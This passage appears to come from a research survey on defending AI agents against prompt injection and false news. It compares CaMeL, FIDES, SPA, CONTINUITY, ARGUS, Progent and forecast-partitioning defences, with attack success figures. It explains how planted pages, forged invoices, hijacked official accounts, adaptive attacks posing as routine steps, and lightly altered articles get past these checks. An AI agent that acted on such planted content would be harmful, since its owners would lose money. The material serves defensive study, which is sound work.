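CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) keeps untrusted text away from the choice of actions by making that choice first. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a privileged model writes a plan from the user's request, and a quarantined model without access to tools processes untrusted data. A separate program runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

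For Harrow, the privileged model might write a plan to fetch the signed price, compare it with yesterday's close, and sell if it has fallen more than 5%. A planted page can't add a sale to this plan, because the privileged model never sees the page. But if the owner asks for a sale whenever the news reports a default, the plan must use the news, and protection then depends on the policy on selling. Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's guarantees require someone to write a correct and complete policy for each tool.

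Narisetty and colleagues cite reported results on AgentDojo in which CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. However, its normal version let through almost a quarter of Choi and colleagues' agent data injections, which fall outside that threat model and pass off a stranger's text as trusted data.

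CaMeL's designers also demonstrated two side channels, which are indirect routes for information to get around the checks. One uses program errors that an attacker triggers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) traces such weaknesses to the plan's language, a restricted form of Python. Errors can redirect a Python program partway through, which makes it hard to work out in advance where information will flow. The paper proposes using a simpler language with limited loops and explicit conditions.

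FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is more flexible because it lets the planning model keep choosing steps as it works. It labels the model's whole context, and the label drops once the model reads an untrusted page. The gate then blocks any later action that requires a higher label.

FIDES can keep the label high by storing an untrusted result in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. For example, the model can pass a Harrow report to the email tool without reading it. If the task requires information from the report, a quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format, such as a number or a yes or no.

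How far an agent can get without reading the data depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same series of tool calls and the same final response solve it whatever the data contain. Forwarding today's Harrow report to the owner is data-independent, but doing whatever is due today in a to-do app is not, because the agent has to read the list to know what to do.

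With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. With the policy checks off, practical attacks succeeded, so hiding text in variables isn't enough alone. With the checks on, FIDES completed on average 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. The variables therefore help mainly by letting the agent still act after it has fetched untrusted data.

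The formal guarantee is weaker than noninterference because FIDES's tracking covers explicit flows but misses some implicit ones. Narisetty and colleagues mention a more practical risk, which is that the deployed version treats unlabeled data as trusted. If a developer added a news feed and forgot to label it, data from that feed could trigger share sales. If the default were untrusted, the same mistake would only block some legitimate sales until someone noticed.

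### A correct plan with the attacker's value in it

An agent can carry out the plan the user wanted and still send money to an attacker. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme and keep its details. On Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice. The right plan is to retrieve the invoice, read the account number and send the money. If an attacker wrote the account number, the agent pays the attacker without deviating from the plan or following any planted instruction.

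In the SPA system, a planning model writes the whole plan before any tool runs. The plan uses a small language with only six kinds of step, so the software can work out every value's label, accounting for implicit flows, before it knows what the values are. If a step would give a tool data that is less trusted than the tool requires, SPA rejects the entire plan. It doesn't tell the planning model why, since an agent that could keep revising a rejected plan might eventually find one that passes.

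Stored results keep their labels, so an untrusted invoice stored on Monday is still untrusted on Tuesday, and so is any summary a model writes of it. The planning model receives only a description of each stored result, not its contents. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) enforces a similar rule at the memory itself. The memory accepts only signed entries, and the software has no function for signing model-written prose or untrusted tool text. It blocked all 100 unauthorised writes in a test, though half of these used forged keys, which any signature check should stop.

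Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and on a second version that splits each task into several linked requests. The table shows the results with SPA's label checks off and on.

| Test | Label checks | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests | On | 29.0% | 0% |
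| Linked requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Linked requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

On single requests, the label checks cut successful attacks from four to none in 949 attempts. Fixing the plan in advance had already stopped almost all attacks, so we learn little from this test about what the labels add. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the test's attacks barely cover the danger in their own invoice example, where a stored value does harm later. In at least two of the attacks counted as successful on linked requests, SPA had rejected the plan, so these look like scoring errors.

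The drawback is much clearer. On single requests, the label checks rejected about 53% of plans, mostly because the plans passed outside data to a tool that required trusted data. Many of the rejected plans were legitimate. Under such a policy, SPA would block payment of Acme's genuine invoice as well as the forged one.

### Letting an untrusted value through

Useful agents therefore need exceptions. Endorsement deliberately raises an untrusted value's label after a check, so that the value can determine an action. Without it, an agent can't carry out a request such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email proposes one, because the action depends on an untrusted email.

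An endorsement needs to apply to one exact value. If a program approves an invoice amount of $50 but records only that "the amount" has passed, an attacker who can alter the data afterwards could change it to $150 and keep the approval. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) prevents this by recording each field's source and a hash of its value. A signed release then allows that one value, from that source, to fill one field in one task before an expiry time. The release can also set limits, such as an amount between $0.01 and $200. The altered amount of $150 is within those limits, but its hash doesn't match, so the release doesn't cover it.

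Legitimate software sometimes has to change a value after approval. For example, a payment system might approve a merchant's nickname, which another program then replaces with an account number. If that program inserts the attacker's account and signs the result, a final check of the signature alone will accept it. CONTINUITY also requires a trusted directory's signature on the link between the nickname and the account.

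CONTINUITY allowed no harmful action in 2,560 generated attacks. It completed all 700 ordinary tasks and held back 200 unclear ones for further approval. A simpler system, with a policy check at the start and a permit for the exact action at the end, let 65.6% of the attacks through because it didn't check changes in between. Zheng and Yang work for the company behind CONTINUITY, and they designed the attacks from 32 templates they wrote, without running a language model. They present the results as evidence that the code follows its rules, not as an estimate of real attack rates, which seems right.

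Even a perfectly enforced endorsement reopens part of the route that the gate had closed. Write e(U) for the values that the check releases from untrusted text. The most the system can now guarantee is

D(T, U) = D(T, U′) whenever e(U) = e(U′).

The attacker can still influence the decision by choosing which values the check releases. How much he gains depends on the action. If he controls only an invoice amount and the limit is 20,000 cents, he can cause a payment of at most $200 per release, and none of the money reaches him if the account number comes from a trusted directory.

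Strictly limiting the output format gives almost no protection when the decision is whether to sell or hold. Suppose a quarantined model reads a report and may answer only "yes" or "no" to whether Harrow has defaulted. The limit keeps planted instructions from getting through as text, but a false report of a default still produces a "yes", which is enough to trigger the sale.

The check therefore has to cover the claim or its source, not just its format. Some systems ask the user for approval, but people who get many requests tend to approve them without much thought. The request can also repeat the agent's mistake, as it did when coding agents asked Choi and colleagues for permission to run a stranger's command.

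The owner could instead let an unsigned report trigger only an extra check of the signed price. That is much safer than letting it trigger a sale, but it still gives the attacker some influence. If the agent normally checks once an hour, the attacker can publish a report during a brief dip below −5% and make the agent see a price it would otherwise have missed.

### Checking whether the evidence supports an action

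Some requests leave nearly all the details to outside text. A user who asks an agent to pay his latest electricity bill hasn't given an amount or an account, so a strict gate would refuse every payment. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tries to handle such requests by checking whether an action follows from legitimate evidence.

ARGUS records what the agent reads and does in a graph that links each item to whatever led to it. When new text arrives, a model divides it into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous, depending on whether it fits the task and has support from earlier benign material. Before the agent takes an action that changes something, such as sending money, ARGUS uses further model calls to check whether benign passages support each detail of the action and whether the action stays within the user's request. If someone has added a line to a bill telling the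 agent to send the same amount to a second account as a service charge, ARGUS blocks the extra payment because nothing earlier supports that charge.

The researchers hired four regular users of agents, who wrote 320 attacks on 40 such tasks. Both the agent and the checks ran on GPT-4o-mini. ARGUS cut the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 35 of the 40 tasks with ARGUS and 37 without it. Under attack, however, it completed the user's task only 34.1% of the time with ARGUS, slightly less than the 38.4% without it.

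Weng and colleagues then gave the attack writers the defence's full design and a record of how it had handled each attempt. The rewritten attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time. Most types barely improved, but attacks hidden in messages between agents rose from one success in 40 to six. Such messages normally contain claims about what the user wants, so a false claim there looks less out of place.

One of the rewritten attacks used a forged invoice, and ARGUS let the payment through. The attacker's account was the only account in the evidence, the payment followed from the invoice, and the user had asked for the invoice to be paid. Weng and colleagues describe this as a failure to authenticate the data and suggest adding signed records and checks on who issued a document.

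A planted report about Harrow would probably succeed in the same way, because the owner asked for a sale on a default and the report describes one. ARGUS's "benign" label is a model's judgement of how well a passage fits with other text, so it isn't evidence of who published the passage. The 3.8% figure is a poor measure of this weakness because the benchmark mostly adds hostile text to genuine material, which can still contradict the hostile text.

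### Attackers who know about the gate

Most reported successes of these gates come from tests on fixed sets of attacks that weren't designed to defeat them. This is a serious limitation, because defences that rely on models or filters also did well on fixed tests. Narisetty and colleagues describe an earlier study of twelve such defences, many of which had reported almost no successful attacks. Attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

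In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on Progent, a defence that works outside the model and allows or blocks tool calls according to written rules. They discuss CaMeL, FIDES and several other such defences but did not test them. A model writes Progent's rules and can loosen them during a task, so that model is the obvious target. The attack described the harmful action as a routine, already approved step to try to get the model to add it to the permitted actions.

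The agent and the rule-writing model were both Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The table gives averages over three runs, all under attack.

| Measure | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded: banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attacks that succeeded: team messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attacks that succeeded: office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
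| Attacks that succeeded: average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's tasks completed: average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent remained effective against this attack. The office tasks lower the averages because attacks on them failed even without a defence. Without those tasks, the averages are 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%, which is still a large reduction.

The adaptive attack did worse overall than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that making the action sound routine also made the agent less likely to carry it out, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. In banking, the adaptive attack did slightly better than the standard one. They dismiss the 1.8-percentage-point rise as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than the standard deviation they report for either figure. The rise is too small to count as breaking the defence, but the test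 would be worth repeating with more tasks.

With the defence, the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed fell by about two-fifths, and runs needed roughly 15 times as many model calls. The study was small, with eight user tasks in each area and one hand-written attack. The researchers, who work for a company that builds security tools of this kind, say the result doesn't establish that such gates are harder to beat in general. They did not try an attack that uses only permitted actions.

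A false report about Harrow is that kind of attack, because the owner permits the agent to sell. Progent checks a tool's name and the values the agent gives it, but not where those values came from, so it would allow a sale of 200 Harrow shares whether the reason was a signed price or a planted page. A gate of this type can't simply start tracking origins because, as Narisetty and colleagues point out, software that monitors only the tools' inputs and outputs can't trace how the model turned untrusted text into an order. It would have to label everything the model writes after reading such text as untrusted, and then refuse many legitimate actions, as SPA did.

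## When the authenticated source is wrong, or no source is authenticated

Software can trace every value to an authenticated source and still sell in response to a false report, if the report really came from that source. Signatures did not stop the insiders in Patil's tests of RAGShield, and ARGUS paid a forged invoice because no other evidence contradicted it. False news reports have also come from real official accounts that attackers had taken over.

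### Two hijacked accounts

The Associated Press's false report of explosions at the White House went out on Twitter at 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, according to the Californian broadcaster KQED. The Associated Press (2013) reported that it denied the story at 1:12. It also reported that the Dow Jones industrial average fell more than 150 points and that oil prices and US bond yields dipped. By 1:45 the Dow was more than 120 points above the previous day's close, Memmott (2013) reported for NPR. An agent that sold in the first few minutes would have had to buy its shares back at a higher price.

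On 9 January 2024, an attacker used the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to announce falsely that the agency had approved exchange-traded funds holding bitcoin. Fortune (2025) reports that bitcoin rose from about $46,730 to just below $48,000, then fell to around $45,200 after the SEC denied the announcement. An agent that bought at the top and sold at the bottom would have lost about 6%. Traders were already waiting for the decision, and the SEC did approve the funds the next day, so a filter for implausible claims would probably not have blocked the post.

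According to statements the SEC (2024) published afterwards, the attacker had the phone number linked to the account moved to another SIM card, then reset the password. Six months earlier, staff had asked X to switch off multi-factor authentication because they were having trouble logging in, and it was still off. The Department of Justice's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months* adds that an accomplice got control of the number by impersonating its holder with a forged identity card. Readers who trusted the account could not have known how weakly the SEC protected it.

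The table shows how each post would have fared against checks that an agent could run.

| Check | Associated Press post | SEC post |
|---|---|---|
| Secure connection to the platform | Passes | Passes |
| Account on the approved list | Passes | Passes |
| Recent and not a repeat | Passes | Passes |
| No denial within 10 minutes | Fails | Passes |
| No denial within 20 minutes | Fails | Fails |
| Same news on the organisation's main channel | Fails | Fails |

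The last check is the most useful because it doesn't depend on how quickly the victim notices. The false report never appeared on the Associated Press's news wire, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* (2013). The SEC publishes its decisions on its website and uses social media only to amplify them. An approved list should therefore name specific channels, such as the SEC's website, not just organisations. Requiring a signature would also have exposed both posts if each organisation kept its signing key off the platform, because taking over an account doesn't give an attacker that key.

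Main channels can carry falsehoods too, as the SEC's filing system did with the false Avon offer, because it accepts documents from outsiders.

Software that waits for a denial also has to check sources other than the one that published the claim. The SEC's chairman denied the bitcoin announcement on his own account at 4:26 p.m., 15 minutes after the post. No correction appeared on the hijacked account until 4:42, so an agent that followed only that account would have had no warning for 31 minutes.

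### Requiring two sources to agree

Suppose that each of three authenticated sources has a 5% chance of carrying a false report that Harrow has defaulted, and that these failures are independent. If the owner's software acts only when at least two sources agree, the chance that it accepts a false report is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007,

or about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single source. The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two sources can fail, and the second covers all three failing.

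The rule also affects how often the software acts on a real default. The table compares four rules for two companies. Each source has a 60% chance of reporting the first company's default in time and a 20% chance of reporting the second's.

| Software acts when | False report accepted | True default caught, good coverage | True default caught, thin coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen source reports | 5% | 60% | 20% |
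| Any of the three reports | 14% | 94% | 49% |
| Two of the three report | 0.7% | 65% | 10% |
| All three report | 0.01% | 22% | 0.8% |

With good coverage, requiring two of three sources is better in both respects than relying on one. With thin coverage, which a small haulage company probably gets, the two-of-three rule misses half of the true defaults that a single source would have caught. These figures assume that outlets choose their stories independently. Real outlets tend to cover or miss the same events, which would bring the other rules closer to the first row.

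Independence matters even more for the false reports. If all three outlets reprint one agency's story, a single failure at the agency reaches all of them, and the risk is back to 5% however many the software requires. Even a small shared weakness removes much of the gain. If there is a 1% chance of an event that corrupts all three at once, the risk under the two-of-three rule becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.007 ≈ 0.017,

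which is more than double.

The same problem affects how confident the owner should be. In the earlier example, one authenticated report raised the probability of a default from 0.15 to 0.91. A second, independent agency with the same error rates would raise it to

(0.15 × 0.60²) / (0.15 × 0.60² + 0.85 × 0.01²) ≈ 0.998.

If the second agency only reprinted the first, the probability would stay at 0.91.

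### One claim that looked like several

Major news organisations can appear to confirm a false claim without being hacked. NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) describes a case on 7 April 2025. A television interviewer asked a White House adviser whether the president would consider pausing new tariffs for 90 days, and he gave a noncommittal answer. Less than two hours later, a small X account apparently turned this into a headline saying the president was considering a pause. A much larger account repeated it, CNBC put it in an on-screen banner, and Reuters published a story citing CNBC. The value of US shares swung by $2.4 trillion within ten minutes.

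Both reports were authentic, and an agent that required CNBC and Reuters to agree would have accepted the claim. Reuters said in its withdrawal notice, quoted by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that its story drew on the CNBC headline. Jones (2025) points out in *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause'* that the larger X account had cited Reuters. Anyone tracing the claim could have gone in a circle.

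This kind of copying is normal in online news. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, tracked 2.5 million documents that French news organisations published online in 2013. Only about a third of the text was original. Outlets may reuse text from the news agencies they subscribe to, but they also copied one another. Excluding agency material, only 3.4% of the documents named the competing outlet they had copied, so software can't find copies by looking for credits. The study detected only identical wording, so the actual amount of copying was probably higher.

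The study also shows why waiting for a second report is a poor test when time is short. Stories took an average of 169 minutes to reach other outlets' readers, though a quarter took less than four minutes. The fastest follow-ups contained only about half as much original text as the slowest. A second report that arrives soon enough for a quick trade is therefore especially likely to be a copy, while a report based on separate work may come hours later, after Harrow's shares have collapsed.

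*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) notes that the two-source rule in newsrooms counts independent sources, not publications. Grouping all reports of the same event and counting the group once would remove the copies, but it would also discard real confirmations. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a finer test, which has a language model trace each article's support for the claim to its origin and requires at least two different origins. Two articles based on the same press release have one origin, while articles by two reporters who gathered the facts separately have two.

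That is a sensible definition, but the model applies it by reading the articles, and an attacker can give each planted article its own invented witness. It is safer for the operator to decide in advance which sources are independent. For Harrow, these might be the company's regulatory filings, a notice from its lender and the news agency's own reporting, since each would normally learn of a default in a different way. The software would still have to exclude agency stories that only repeat a filing.

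A share price signed by the exchange doesn't reliably confirm a report, because the price can fall when other traders read the same false report. The false offer moved Avon's shares by far more than 5%, so a false report of default could plausibly push Harrow's past the owner's limit. The agent would then sell on an authentic price without reading the report. Tracking the origin of data inside the agent can't prevent this, because the false report affected the market before the price reached the agent.

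### Separate forecasts from separate evidence

If no report has an authenticated source, software can't tell how many sources there are, but it can still limit the influence of each article. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed RobustRAG, which splits the retrieved passages into separate groups, gets an answer from each group, and combines the answers so that a few bad ones can't control the result. For some questions, they could prove a minimum quality for the final answer, even if an attacker knows the defence, as long as the attacker can add only a limited number of passages.

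The simplest way to combine forecasts is to take the median, the middle value when they are in order. The table shows seven forecasts of whether Harrow has defaulted. In each row, the attacker replaces the lowest honest forecasts with 0.95, which moves the median as far as possible.

| Forecasts the attacker controls | All seven in order | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.15 |
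| 1 | 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.25, 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.25, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.18, 0.20, 0.25, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the attacker controls fewer than half of the forecasts, the median stays within the range of the honest forecasts. If he controls more than half, he can set the median to any value.

The same arithmetic applies to a true report. If only one article has reported a real default, it affects one forecast in seven, and the median rises only to 0.18. The owner wants the agent to act at this point, before everyone else has the news.

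*The Corroboration Illusion* tested this defence by taking the median of several forecasts, one from each article that passed the relevance filter and one made with no article. With one planted article, 18% of opposed forecasts flipped, not far above the 12% to 13% that flip by chance. With five planted articles and about seven forecasts in total, 52% flipped, compared with 74% without the defence. The median also improved accuracy on clean news, lowering the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. It did so because these small models raise their probabilities when they read many articles at once, so better models might not benefit.

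Zhang and Stadie assigned each passage in the archive to one of eight parts, ran eight forecasts that could each search only one part, and took the median, so one planted article could reach at most one forecast. This cut the flip rate on stock questions from 82% to 14%, but the 82% comes from a test that forced the article into all eight forecasts. When the systems did their own searching on the ForecastBench questions, the rate fell only from 22% to 14%. That smaller drop is a better guide to what an operator would gain.

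Four planted articles that described the event from different angles raised the flip rate with partitioning from 15% to 38%, because they ended up in several parts. An unpartitioned group of eight forecasts flipped 33% of the time under the same attack, so the defence no longer helped. Partitioning limits the influence of each article, but without authentication one person can publish as many articles as they like. If each authenticated source had only one vote, the attacker would have to compromise most of the sources, but neither forecasting study tested this.

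### Filtering articles by how they read

Another approach is to remove articles that look fabricated. *The Corroboration Illusion* used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × the sum of log p(token given the tokens before it)].

Language models usually generate likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. The planted articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine news. A cut-off that removed 5% of genuine articles removed every planted one, or 92% when a different model was used to measure perplexity. But when the researchers made the generating model produce less predictable words, the filter caught only 31% of the planted articles, and 67% of opposed forecasts flipped.

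Zhang and Stadie instead had the forecasting model judge each passage and discard those it considered fabricated. The filter removed 99.7% of the fabricated articles and cut the flip rate on stock questions from 74% to 23%, roughly the rate with no fabricated article present. It also eliminated the loss of accuracy on questions where the fabricated article pointed to the wrong outcome.

But the filter also discarded 34% of genuine passages and 47% of the genuine fresh articles used as controls. Of the forecasts that had been large enough to act on, only 37% were still large enough and in the same direction after filtering. Such a filter could easily remove a true report of a default from the Harrow agent's input.

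An attacker can get past this filter by changing one fact in a genuine article. The filter removed only 35% of these altered articles, and the attack flipped 32% of forecasts with or without it. Invented stories flipped 74% of forecasts without the filter, so the filter still reduces what an attacker can achieve.

### Using both defences

Multiple invented articles defeat partitioning but not the filter, while an altered article often passes the filter but reaches only one part of the archive. Zhang and Stadie therefore combined the defences by filtering the passages within each part. The table shows the flip rates when the systems did their own searching. In a repeat run with no planted articles and no defence, 9% of opposed forecasts flipped.

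| Planted articles | Partitioning alone | Partitioning and filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 invented | 15% | 11% |
| 4 invented, different angles | 38% | 11% |
| 1 altered | 12% | 6% |
| 4 altered | 17% | 7% |
| 8 altered | 18% | 14% |
| 16 altered | 26% | 18% |

The combination protected against four articles of either kind. With sixteen altered articles, the flip rate was 18%, 11 percentage points higher than with four, which met the researchers' preset criterion for failure. But this test had only 42 questions, and 18% isn't statistically different from the 9% that flipped with no attack. The result is better evidence that protection weakens as the attacker adds articles than that sixteen are enough to defeat it. The researchers didn't test larger numbers, or articles written to get past the filter.

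On days without an attack, the combined defence still changed 29% of decisions, compared with 9% for a simple repeat run, so the defence accounted for about 20 percentage points of the change. It discarded 39% of the genuine passages it read. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%, and each forecast needed 48 model calls. Neither defence alone measurably reduced accuracy, but the tests couldn't detect a difference of a few points.

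Partitioning the archive requires control over the search index, because someone has to assign each passage to a part before any search. A system that searches the open web uses another company's index, and all of its agents can find the same planted page. Zhang and Stadie conclude that such systems can use only the filter, even though those systems found the planted article in about nine runs out of ten.

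This may be slightly too pessimistic. *The Corroboration Illusion* separated the articles after a search had returned them, which doesn't require control of the index. An operator could do the same with web results, or let each agent read only certain websites. Neither study tested this on agents that choose their next search based on what they have just read. An attacker could also publish on several websites, and syndication could spread his story to others. A breaking story about Harrow would have few genuine articles, so he might not need many pages to hold a majority.

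### Whether to act on unauthenticated news

Such news may still be worth using because it may be the first sign of a real default. The leading systems on ForecastBench search the news widely, and a system limited to a few authenticated feeds would miss much of what they find. But more news doesn't always improve a forecast. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, adding news worsened the basic forecaster's Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250, before any attack. Market prices on the same questions scored 0.074. These were small models, so the result is weak evidence about the best systems, but an operator should measure whether unauthenticated news helps before accepting its risks.

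For an agent that can trade, the decision depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that selling on a false report costs the owner 5% of the holding, and that waiting for confirmation of a true default costs 20%. If waiting always exposes a false report, selling immediately is better when

0.20 × P > 0.05 × (1 − P),

where P is the probability that the report is true. This holds whenever P is above 0.2, so the owner could reasonably sell on a report that is probably false.

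But the attacker influences P. On an ordinary day, when the chance of a default is 0.01, a report with the news agency's error rates has a 0.38 probability of being true, so selling makes sense. If an attacker gets a planted report through on 1.4% of the days when nothing has happened, P falls to 0.2. At higher rates, selling immediately loses money on average. The owner can't directly observe how often planted reports get through, and an agent that trades on unauthenticated news gives attackers a reason to plant more.

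A safer rule is to let an unauthenticated report prompt the agent to check the claim, but never to sell. If the agent read that Harrow had defaulted, it would check the company's regulatory filings and the news agency's feed, and sell only if an authenticated source confirmed the default. For the reasons above, a fall in the share price shouldn't count as confirmation. If the agent found no confirmation, it would hold the shares and tell the owner about the report. Zhang and Stadie suggest a related rule that would give less weight to events that only one source reports, but they haven't tested it or measured how much genuine news it would discard.

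The owner then loses money when an unregistered source is right and the authenticated ones are slow. He might accept that for a sale, where acting on a false report is costly, but the tradeoff is different for a forecast that a person reads before deciding anything. In that case, the software can make one forecast from authenticated news and another from everything it found, and show both. If the first gives a 3% chance of default and the second 80%, the reader knows the difference comes from unauthenticated reports and can look into them.

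An owner who can't accept the delay could let unauthenticated reports trigger sales of up to, say, 10% of the original holding per day. Under the costs above, selling that 10% would save him 2% of the holding in a real default and lose him 0.5% on a day with a false report. The limit has to apply to all such reports together, or ten planted articles could trigger the sale of everything in one morning. Even then, an attacker who planted a story on each of 20 trading days could cost him about 10% of the holding if he bought the shares back each time.
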